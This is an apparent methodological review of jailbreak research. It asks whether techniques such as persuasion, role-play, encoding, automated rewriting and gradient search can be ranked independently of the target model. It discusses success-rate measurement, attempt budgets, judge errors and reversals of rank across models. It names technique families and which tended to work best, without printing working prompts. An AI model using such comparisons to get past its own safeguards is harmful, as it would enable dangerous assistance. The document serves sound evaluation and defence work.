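# Can Jailbreak Techniques Be Ranked by Difficulty Independently of the Target Model?

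## What it would mean to rank jailbreak techniques

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI system to comply with a request its safeguards should refuse. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, to turn down requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harm. A jailbreak rewrites such a request, or surrounds it with other text, so that the system answers anyway. Researchers have described dozens of ways to do this: Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, surveyed 43 methods from 36 papers. Five broad kinds recur in the literature:

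- **Role-play:** a person writes a character or a fictional scene in which the forbidden answer seems to belong.
- **Persuasion:** the prompt argues for the request, with appeals to authority, evidence, urgency or feeling.
- **Encoding or translation:** the attacker puts the request into a cipher, an unusual spelling or a language that safety training covered thinly.
- **Automated rewriting:** a second language model rewords the request over and over, often with the replies as feedback.
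- **Gradient search:** a program uses a model's internal calculations to find strings of text that make compliance more likely.

Each of these is a technique, meaning a general way of building a jailbreak. A variant is one concrete prompt or conversation built with a technique, and only variants can be run and scored. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the steps formally. The attacker applies a transformation T to a harmful request P, and the model M replies to T(P). A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, then decides whether the reply fulfils the original request P. The judge does not need T(P), which may hide what the attacker wanted.

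A technique such as persuasion can transform a prompt in a very large number of ways. In Xu and colleagues' survey, methods yield anywhere from fewer than ten to more than a hundred variants for a given goal. A success rate for "persuasion" is therefore an average over whichever persuasive prompts someone chose to write, and a poor result may only mean that those prompts were badly written.

The boundaries between techniques are also partly a matter of choice. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al.) puts misspellings, paraphrases and rare languages into one family, "encoding and obfuscation". *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal et al., 2026) classes misspelling and paraphrase as "perturbation" and keeps encoding separate. It also requires every prompt to fall into exactly one category, whereas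 *Guarding the Guardrails* labels combinations. Two studies that rank encoding differently may therefore be ranking different groups of techniques.

### The target is a system

The target of a jailbreak is usually a model version together with its settings, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its filters, rather than a bare model. Xu and colleagues sort defences by where they act: on the incoming text, in the system prompt, in the model's training, during the generation of the reply, or on the finished reply. A technique that defeats the model's training can still fail if a filter blocks the input or the output.

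A small change to a model's safeguards can create a new target. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside its Claude Fable 5 model to block dangerous cybersecurity requests, and set them to block a wider range of borderline requests than it had for earlier models. Changing the threshold for blocking requests changes which attacks get through, even though the underlying model stays the same.

Comparisons between models often mix different kinds of target for this reason. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with whatever protection those include. It tests open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, locally and without safety classifiers. This is sensible, since a motivated attacker would face the models under those conditions. But if a technique works better on the open-weight models,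 the reason may be the missing classifiers.

### Strength and effort

A "difficult" jailbreak may be hard for the target to resist or hard for the attacker to carry out. The first sense is attack strength, meaning how readily a technique succeeds against targets. Researchers usually measure it by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which a judge counts the attack as successful, though counting rules vary between studies. The second is attack effort, meaning the time, money, computation, queries to the target, or expertise the attacker needs to succeed.

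An invented example shows how far rankings by strength and effort can differ. An attacker tries two techniques on the same chatbot, with the same 100 harmful goals. A role-play text from a public forum takes two minutes to adapt and succeeds on 60 goals. A gradient search takes a week of a specialist's time and $500 of computing, and succeeds on 10. The role-play text therefore ranks first by strength and last by effort.

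Real tests show the same separation. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, whose team tests safeguards with most of the leading developers, reported a 100% success rate across frontier models, even though better safeguards had made the attacks much harder. The success rate alone would not have revealed that improvement. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI instead measured what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts.

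However, "held" only means held against a given amount of effort. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that did elicit cyberattack assistance from GPT-5.6 Sol. More attempts and more skilled attackers generally mean more successes, so a figure for strength needs to be reported with the amount of effort involved.

Neither quantity measures harm. A strong technique that takes little effort may unlock only information that any search engine returns. The common label "universal jailbreak" also doesn't indicate how strong a technique is across targets. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works for many different requests, so an attack can be universal against one chatbot and useless against another. An attack transfers when it is built on one target and succeeds against another.

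### Three possible answers

The question of a target-independent ranking concerns strength first, and it has three candidate answers.

On the *technique view*, strength is a property of the technique alone. Targets differ in robustness, their tendency to resist attacks, but a stronger technique is stronger against every target. On the *pair view*, strength belongs to a technique and a target together, so we can't say whether persuasion is stronger than encoding without naming the target. On the *population view*, strength is a property of the technique relative to a stated population of targets. Similarly, an exam question can be hard for ten-year-olds and easy for university students, but its difficulty can be measured once the examiner specifies who is taking the exam.

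Two invented tables make the difference concrete. Each gives the success rates of three techniques against three targets. In this one the order is the same in every column:

| Technique | Target X | Target Y | Target Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 94% | 80% | 50% |
| Role-play | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Encoding | 50% | 20% | 6% |

Target X is the easiest to break and target Z the most robust, but persuasion works best and encoding works worst on all three targets. Persuasion's lead is 14 percentage points on X and 30 on Y and Z, but most of that variation comes from the percentage scale, which leaves little room for differences near 0% and 100%.

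Statisticians avoid the squeeze by using log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A success rate of 80% means odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.4. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 94% has log-odds of about 2.8. Persuasion leads role-play by about 1.4 in log-odds on every target in the table, and role-play leads encoding by the same margin. One number for each technique and one for each target are enough to reproduce all nine cells. Real data with this pattern would be good evidence for the technique view.

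The scale matters in practice because success rates against well-defended targets are close to zero. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance that a jailbreak seeking help with chemical weapons breaks the safeguards within one attempt at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap is only about four percentage points, but the odds differ more than fourfold.

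The next table differs from the one above only in the column for target Y:

| Technique | Target X | Target Y | Target Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 94% | 20% | 50% |
| Role-play | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Encoding | 50% | 80% | 6% |

Encoding is now the best technique against Y and the worst against X and Z. No single score for encoding can reproduce its row, even after accounting for each target's overall robustness. The technique-target interaction is the part of the results that neither the technique's average strength nor the target's average robustness explains.

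One can still average across the three targets, which gives success rates of 55% for persuasion, 50% for role-play and 45% for encoding. But suppose target Z leaves the market and a second system that behaves just like Y replaces it. The averages become 45% for persuasion, 60% for role-play and 70% for encoding. The ranking reverses although no technique has changed. An average over targets is only as meaningful as the choice of targets, which is why the population view requires stating them.

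A crossing like this counts against the technique view, but it is compatible with both the population view and the pair view. Choosing between those two depends on whether averages carry over to new targets. A researcher could test this by randomly splitting a large set of targets in half, ranking the techniques on each half and comparing the two orders. If the orders agree closely, the population view is correct, even with many crossings in individual columns. If the order on one half doesn't predict the order on the other, an average strength has little use and the pair view is right.

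Techniques may rank in the same order on three targets because one company trained all three, or because all three run without filters. A shared order therefore supports the technique view only if the targets differ in developer, training and surrounding defences. With 20 goals in each cell, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, so chance will produce some reversals even if the true order never changes.

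The answer probably differs by technique. Xu and colleagues describe one class of attacks as exploiting "specific, model-dependent weaknesses", such as poor handling of particular languages. A model may or may not have such a gap, which fits the pair view. The paper attributes the success of human-designed strategies, such as persuasion, to language models' general tendency to be helpful and follow instructions. A weakness that all targets share would give a technique a more stable rank. But this is an argument about mechanisms, and models that share a tendency can still have very different filters.

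### Who needs a ranking

Developers need to decide what to fix first. Zhou and colleagues complain that safety work lacks a clear plan based on risk, because the severity of any given weakness is hard to evaluate. For a developer with one product, the pair view is good enough to begin with, because the column for that product shows which techniques get through. It helps less when a rival reports a new attack and the developer must judge how urgent it is before testing it.

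Bug bounties pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, so someone has to decide what each report is worth. Anthropic runs such a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. There can be many jailbreaks to price. AI Frontiers describes research that combined simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. A company can price these by their effect on its own system, but companies that shared a price list would need a rating that means the same thing at each of them. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is a step towards such a rating. Its score rises with the share of listed vendors and models that a tactic defeats, which is essentially the population view.

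Governments and standards bodies have a similar need, but they had no way to meet it in June 2026. After reports that researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the flaw was. CNAS, a Washington think tank, recommends that the government reproduce each reported attack and test it against models across the industry, which would supply the results for other models that a single-company report lacks. By November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a jailbreak rating modelled on the scoring system for software vulnerabilities, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). Severity ratings cover more than strength, but a safety standard that required products to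 withstand "strong" attacks would be hard to enforce if the list of strong attacks were different for every product.

Test designers depend on the answer most directly. MLCommons, a consortium that builds shared benchmarks, scores a system on 1,200 ordinary harmful prompts, scores it again with jailbreaks applied, and reports the difference, which depends on the jailbreaks used. Maple and colleagues warn that an apparent gain in robustness may only reflect a change in the mix of attacks, and that well-publicised styles such as role-play tend to crowd out less visible ones. A designer who replaces an old attack with a new one needs to know their relative strength to compare scores from one year to the next. The population view is sufficient for this, as long as the designer keeps a fixed set of targets and measures both attacks on it.

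## What an attack success rate measures

To compute an attack success rate, a researcher has to choose the harmful goals, the number of tries per goal and the judge. Each choice can change which technique ranks highest, even when the target model stays the same.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), the fullest analysis of this problem, treats a success rate as an estimate, much like the survival rate in a clinical trial. Doctors use the results from patients in a trial to estimate how a drug will do for future patients. Likewise, a researcher who reports that one technique beats another is making a claim about more than the prompts and replies in the test.

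The quantity behind the estimate, which they call α, is the probability that an attack succeeds. Three things fix its value:

- **Success criteria:** what counts as a successful reply, according to an ideal judge who makes no mistakes.
- **Goal distribution:** the population of harmful requests that the test goals are supposed to represent.
- **Conditions:** what the attacker knows and may do, including how many tries each goal gets.

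Chouldechova and colleagues then set two requirements for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two values of α must be worth comparing. A trial that compared three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one would fail this requirement, however many patients it enrolled. The second, measurement validity, is that each measured rate must accurately estimate its own α. In practice, a list of prompts stands in for the goal distribution and a fallible judge for the ideal one, and either can be a poor substitute. Confidence intervals don't address these problems, because they only describe random variation from sampling.

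### One try against 392

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues published a technique that leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each next word. They reported a success rate of 0.89 against Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, compared with 0.31 for gradient search, and concluded that their technique was more effective.

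Chouldechova and colleagues examined how the experiment produced the two numbers. The new technique drew eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per goal. A scoring program picked the most promising reply, and the judge assessed that one. Gradient search ran for 500 steps and then drew a single reply. So 0.89 is roughly the share of goals on which at least one of the 392 replies complied, and 0.31 is the share on which the single reply complied.

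The effect of extra tries is easy to work out. Suppose that each try at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If an attack succeeds on 1% of tries (p = 0.01) and gets K = 392 tries, the chance that they all fail is 0.99^392, or about 0.02, so its success rate under this counting rule would be about 98%. If p were the same for every goal, a value of 0.0056 would be enough to produce the published 0.89.

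This doesn't prove that gradient search was the better technique. The formula applies to one goal at a time, while a success rate is an average over goals that may differ greatly. If one attack has a 1% chance on each of 100 goals, and another always succeeds on one goal and never on the other 99, both have a one-try success rate of 1%. With 392 tries, the first reaches about 98% and the second stays at 1%. Converting a one-try rate into a many-try rate therefore requires results for each goal. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count gradient search as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps had worked.

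They also reran part of the original study, drawing 49 replies per goal at every setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single try stayed near 0.2 at all but the most random settings, while the share of goals with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily as the sampling became more random. Random sampling lowered the chance of success on many goals but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and repeated tries turn a slight chance into a likely success. Most of the technique's apparent strength therefore came from the number of tries.

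### The plain request as a rival

If repetition has this much effect, a technique should be compared with the plain request repeated equally often. Many studies try the plain request only once. For instance, Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 techniques, at about 50 tries per goal, with a baseline of one reply to each unmodified request. The baseline success rate was 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most resistant models in their study.

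Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to the same model 50 times each, and at least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best technique in the original study had scored 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. On these numbers, repeating an unmodified request would rank above most of the published jailbreaks.

The 0.83 figure needs some caution because the judge differed from the one in the original study, the sampling temperature (the main setting for randomness) was a very high 2.0, and many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) avoid the last two problems in a later experiment, reported in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They put 50 requests that were more plainly harmful to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. Their strictest judge had counted no successes with one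 reply per request, but with 100 replies it counted successes on 50% of the requests. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. The best of the eight jailbreak techniques tested on this model reached 30% by the same judge, with far fewer replies per request. The baseline is therefore strong even under normal settings, though lower than 0.83.

### Rankings that reverse with the budget

Giving every technique the same number of tries removes the unfairness, but the ranking still depends on that number. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 techniques under a shared limit on calls to the target and recorded the success rate at each number of calls. One technique, tree search, uses a second language model to propose many rewordings and develop the most promising. Another, random resampling, makes small random changes to the text and tries again. Against Llama 3.1 8B, tree search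 led by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but random resampling led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100.

Each order is correct for the number of requests it assumes. Tree search is the greater worry if a provider suspends accounts after a handful of suspicious requests, and resampling matters more if an attacker can keep sending them. Anyone making a single ranking "by strength" would have to choose one of these situations.

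Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna 7B, another small open-weight model. In their main test, automated rewriting succeeded on 64% of goals, and nested fiction, a form of role-play with stories inside stories, succeeded on 32%. Rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while the fiction prompt got one reply. When they cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds and gave the fiction prompt five replies, rewriting fell to 16% and nested fiction rose to 66%.

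That swing can't be attributed entirely to the number of replies. Rewriting also lost four of its five starting points, and each of its revisions builds on the one before, so it explored fewer kinds of prompt. Because the experiment changed both the budget and the structure of the search, it can't separate their effects. But published comparisons also differ in both respects, usually unintentionally.

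The choice of variants raises a similar problem within a single technique. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested automated rewriting on the open-weight model Mistral 7B in nine configurations: three sets of instructions for the attacking model, each with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. The best configuration succeeded on 69% of goals. The average over all nine was lower, at 39.7%, partly because three of them stopped after one round. An attacker who tried several configurations would have succeeded at least once on 88% of goals.

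A paper could report any of these three numbers as the success rate of automated rewriting on Mistral 7B, and the terminology doesn't help readers tell them apart. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one well-known paper uses "Top-1" success to mean that any variant worked on the goal, while another uses it to mean the success rate of the single best variant. Here the first definition would give 88% and the second 69%. A new technique in its best configuration can easily beat an equally strong old one in an average configuration.

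### "Harmful" goals that are harmless

Equal budgets make two values of α comparable, but the measured rates may still be poor estimates of them, partly because of the choice of goals. Chu and colleagues used 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, that were meant to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. Models answered many of these requests without any jailbreak. The one-try baseline ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 across models, and in some categories it reached 0.8 to 0.94.

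Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests asked for nothing a provider forbids. In the adult-content category, one request asked for tips on using adult dating apps and another asked how adult websites run paid subscriptions. The researchers also checked the ten political requests against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying with only one of them would clearly break the policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several asked only whether the model *could* do something, and answering "yes" would hardly break the policy. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 0.80 in the political category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had taken them as a sign that jailbreaks defeat an explicit ban.

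Harmless goals also distort the ranking of techniques. Suppose 40 goals out of 100 are harmless. A technique that leaves the request readable gets 40 successes without breaking any safeguards. A technique that scrambles the request may get fewer, because the target sometimes decodes it incorrectly. The first technique then looks stronger even if both do equally well on the 60 harmful goals.

### How the judge's mistakes enter the rate

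Judges make two kinds of mistake, and both affect the success rate. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For one reply per goal, the success rate that a study will report on average is:

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

The first term counts the real successes that the judge catches, and the second adds the failures that it mistakes for successes.

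Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems. Attacks truly succeed half the time on each, and the judge is right about 80% of replies from each. The reported success rates nevertheless come out at 0.46 and 0.60. This can happen because the same overall accuracy can hide different mixtures of mistakes. The numbers imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second:

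| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | True rate α | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Second system | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

By the same arithmetic, judge errors can reverse the ranking of two techniques on one target. Suppose technique A truly succeeds on 40% of goals and technique B on 30%. If the judge has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.05 on replies to A, A's measured success rate is 35%. If the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 on replies to B, B's measured rate is 48%, well above A's.

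Errors are likely to differ in this way because techniques change the replies as well as the requests. The odd strings that gradient search produces can cause a model to write rambling text that looks compliant but contains nothing useful. Rewriting may make a request milder, so that the target readily answers it. A role-play reply may include so much story that a judge misses the harmful content.

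Human labels support the worry. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels of replies from four open-weight models under several kinds of attack. Judge accuracy varied with the technique, the target and the combination of the two. In one comparison, random resampling had the highest reported success rate, but it dropped to last place when the paper multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful.

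The finding in the title, that judges did little better than chance, probably overstates how bad they are in ordinary use. People labelled only replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the easy refusals and can't show how many real successes that judge missed. The evidence on false positives still matters for any claim about technique-target interaction, because a judge that makes more mistakes on particular technique-target pairs can make techniques appear to change rank between targets when their true order is the same.

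More tries per goal make a false positive more likely, because the formula for repeated attempts also applies to the judge's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues consider a judge that wrongly flags 1% of failed replies. If its mistakes are independent and each goal gets 50 tries, it will report success on about 39.5% of goals even if no attack works. With 100 tries, it would be about 63%. Such false positives may have helped random resampling overtake tree search in He and colleagues' experiment, where an automated judge scored up to 100 replies per goal and the final gap was under five points.

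### Choosing and correcting a judge

Judges also differ in what they count as success. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 330 replies that contained no plain refusal and labelled each by hand. A reply counted as a success only if it showed an understanding of the request and answered it completely, and 73 replies (22%) did. The paper then ran existing judges on the same replies. A model built to screen text for safety violations flagged none of them. Another judge, whose instructions accept partial information or a stated willingness to help, flagged 305, including 98.6% of the hand-labelled successes. The success rate for these replies would therefore be 0%, 22% or 92%, depending on the judge.

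A judge's accuracy can depend on the model that applies the scoring instructions, as well as on the instructions themselves. StrongREJECT is a widely used rubric for scoring whether a reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. Huang and colleagues applied it with the model GPT-4o mini and got an F1 score of 37.5% on their 330 replies. F1 combines the share of real successes a judge finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are right. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, used the rubric with a different model on the same replies and got 85.0%. Mu also tested a judge that splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately. Its false-positive rate on this set was 3.9%, the lowest of the six judges compared.

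If a judge's error rates are known, a researcher can turn the formula round and recover the true rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two systems above, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.6 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.6, which are both 0.5. The false difference disappears only because the calculation uses each system's own error rates. With their average error rates (a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23), the corrected rates would be about 0.38 and 0.62, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23.

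*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this outside jailbreaking. A judge marked two language models' answers to biology questions, and a correction that used the same judge error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. People therefore need to label a sample of replies for each technique, which is expensive and which few jailbreak studies do.

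### Eight techniques under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues show how far all this can move a ranking. They ran eight techniques against three small open-weight models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) with the same 50 harmful goals, and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts a success whenever a reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A classifier, trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, gives each reply a risk score. The third judge is the language model Qwen3 30B with the StrongREJECT rubric. Averaged over the three targets, the success rates were:

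| Technique | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarer languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target itself | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Gradient search | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Genetic search | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
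| Example answers in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation ranks first under keyword matching and last under the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these replies as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, even though the attacker has learned nothing from them.

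The order of the techniques changes with the judge. If the judges differed only in strictness, the rates would fall from one column to the next but the order would stay much the same. Nested fiction scores zero with the classifier and 37.3% with the rubric, while translation does the opposite. Persuasion ranks seventh under keyword matching and first under the rubric.

The study is small and acknowledges its limitations. It ran the full experiment once, claims no statistical significance and did not check the rubric judge against independent human labels. The techniques had unequal budgets, and the record doesn't fully show which candidate replies each judge received. Qwen3 30B also wrote the persuasive prompts that it later judged, so persuasion's first place deserves particular caution. These limitations could not plausibly explain translation's 93-point fall, especially since the replies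 show its cause. The order of the techniques in the middle of the rubric column is much less certain.

### What must be held fixed

Before two techniques can be compared at all, a study has to hold these things constant:

- **The target:** the same model version, system prompt, filters and sampling settings.
- **The goals:** the same requests for both techniques, each checked against a stated policy to confirm that the target should refuse it.
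- **The tries:** the same number of replies per goal and the same rule for stopping, with the plain request repeated equally often as a baseline.
- **The variants:** a stated set for each technique, and one rule for combining them, whether that is the average, the best or any success.
- **The judge:** one written definition of success and one judge, with its error rates measured separately on replies to each technique.

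Attacks that use the same number of replies from the target can require different amounts of computation. Gradient search may run hundreds of steps before it requests a reply, and automated rewriting may call a second model many times for each call to the target. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend recording these kinds of computation separately and reporting success at several budgets. They also recommend repeating the whole run. Even with 50 goals, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so chance can reverse the order of two attacks with similar rates.

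## How the order of techniques changes from target to target

The gap in difficulty between two techniques can vary from target to target while their order stays the same. A single ranking fails to fit every target only if the order reverses on some of them. Studies that run several techniques on several targets under one procedure can show how often the order reverses and how often only the gap changes.

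### One order, uneven gaps

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An automatic scorer flagged possible successes during each attack. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed the flagged replies, and a success needed at least four of their votes. The success rates were:

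| Technique | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Automated rewriting (part of the requests only) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Static obfuscation here means fixed changes to the request, such as encodings and ready-made role-play texts, that don't use the target's replies. The techniques come in the same order in every column. The paper's text at one point calls persuasion the strongest attack on Fable 5.1, but its table shows tree search ahead on that target, with 685 successes to persuasion's 597.

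The size of the gap between techniques varies by target. Tree search succeeded 2.8 times as often as persuasion on Opus 4.8, 12 times as often on Fable 5, and 1.15 times as often on Fable 5.1. The gaps still differ when measured in log-odds, so one strength score per technique could give the right order here but not the right success rates.

Static obfuscation would still rank last if successes were counted per request instead of per attempt. Franco tried six fixed changes on each request and divided the successes by all 46,956 attempts. If a request counted as one success when any of the six changes worked, the success rate would be at most 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5, still below persuasion on both.

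The narrow gap on Fable 5.1 is less certain, because Franco tested that model some months after the other two and used a newer attacker model, Qwen3.8 27B instead of Qwen3 32B. The attacker writes the persuasive prompts, so a better writer could raise persuasion's success rate even if the target were no weaker. Franco replies that a stronger attacker should help both techniques about equally, whereas persuasion had 18 times as many successes on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5 and tree search had less than twice as many. This is only a partial answer, because one-shot persuasion, unlike tree search, can't make up for a weak writer by trying again. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain, and notes that rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the matter.

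Another change in the last round may have made the gap look too small. For tree search on Fable 5.1, the attacker model also did the first scoring. The judges confirmed 94% of the replies it flagged, compared with 72% of the persuasion replies that the usual scorer flagged. A scorer with such a high confirmation rate may be missing real successes, and the judges see only the replies it flags.

The three models also differ in how often they answer at all. Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty reply to 91.0% of the tree search and persuasion attempts, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. Counting only answered prompts gives:

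| Technique | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The order is unchanged, but tree search now works about equally well on all three models, while persuasion still varies by a factor of 14. Franco concludes that these models differ mainly in their resistance to persuasion. The original rates are still the right ones for judging a target as a whole system, since an empty reply gives an attacker nothing. The answered prompts also differ from model to model, and Fable 5 may have given empty replies to exactly those prompts that would otherwise have worked.

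### Reversals hidden in the totals

The stable order partly depends on the mix of requests. On criminal and economic requests, persuasion beat tree search on Fable 5.1 by 160 successes to 115, out of about 1,020. On the same requests, tree search won by 117 to 50 on Opus 4.8 and by 30 to 5 on Fable 5. A benchmark with only these requests would therefore have shown the order of the two techniques reversing between models.

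The order of tree search and automated rewriting is uncertain even overall. A fault stopped the rewriting tests on Fable 5 after 27 of 55 subcategories, so the two overall rates cover different requests. In the four categories that both techniques covered completely, rewriting succeeded 158 times and tree search 121 times. On Opus 4.8, rewriting had more successes on cybersecurity requests (134 to 83) but fewer on social harms such as hate speech (63 to 79). The techniques also had different budgets. Rewriting ran for up to 12 rounds in each of eight parallel searches, while tree search went three levels deep. Franco's data therefore support a coarse order on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with the two feedback-driven techniques above persuasion and persuasion above static obfuscation, but they don't show which of the top two is stronger.

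### Reversals on small open-weight models

The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, whose average rates changed so much with the judge, also shows large differences between targets under a single judge. These are the success rates on 50 goals according to the StrongREJECT rubric:

| Technique | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fiction | 30% | 32% | 50% |
| Persuasion | 22% | 100% | 36% |
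| Gradient search | 18% | 34% | 28% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 8% | 34% | 20% |
| Translation into rarer languages | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| Genetic search | 0% | 64% | 46% |
| Rewriting by the target itself | 0% | 64% | 4% |
| Example answers in the prompt | 0% | 44% | 2% |

Nested fiction ranks first on Llama 2, seventh of eight on Vicuna, and first on Qwen3. Its success rate is no lower on Vicuna than on Llama 2, but it ranks lower because most of the other techniques work so well on Vicuna. Its exact position there means little, since the two techniques just above it had 17 successes each to its 16.

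Some of the reversals are too large to be due to chance. Gradient search beat genetic search 9 successes to 0 on Llama 2 but lost 17 to 32 on Vicuna. Both techniques got one final reply per goal, so the number of replies doesn't explain the change.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two whole orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With n techniques and no ties, it is:

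ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a technique's ranks on the two targets. When tied techniques share their average rank, the correlation is 0.54 between Llama 2 and Qwen3, 0.23 between Vicuna and Qwen3, and −0.28 between Llama 2 and Vicuna. These figures are rough because, with only eight techniques, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

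Agreement between targets is higher with a cruder judge. Under keyword matching, the same three correlations are 0.76, 0.79 and 0.46. Keyword matching scores translation at 92% or more on every target, but many of those replies only translate the request back into English. A judge that repeats the same mistake on every target can make a technique look strong everywhere, so agreement between targets is good evidence only if the judge is sound.

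Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found reversals between broad families of technique. They ran 50 prompts from each of five families on seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Hypothetical framing (presenting the request as fiction, education or a thought experiment) and obfuscation took the top two places on all seven. Role-play, commands to override the safety rules, and plain requests were always behind. But framing won on three models, obfuscation won on three, and they tied on one:

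| Target | Hypothetical framing | Obfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 94% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56% | 56% |
| Phi-4 14B | 32% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 64% |

Obfuscation works about equally well on every target (56% to 72%), while framing depends heavily on the target (18% to 94%). Tree search and persuasion differ in the same way in Franco's study.

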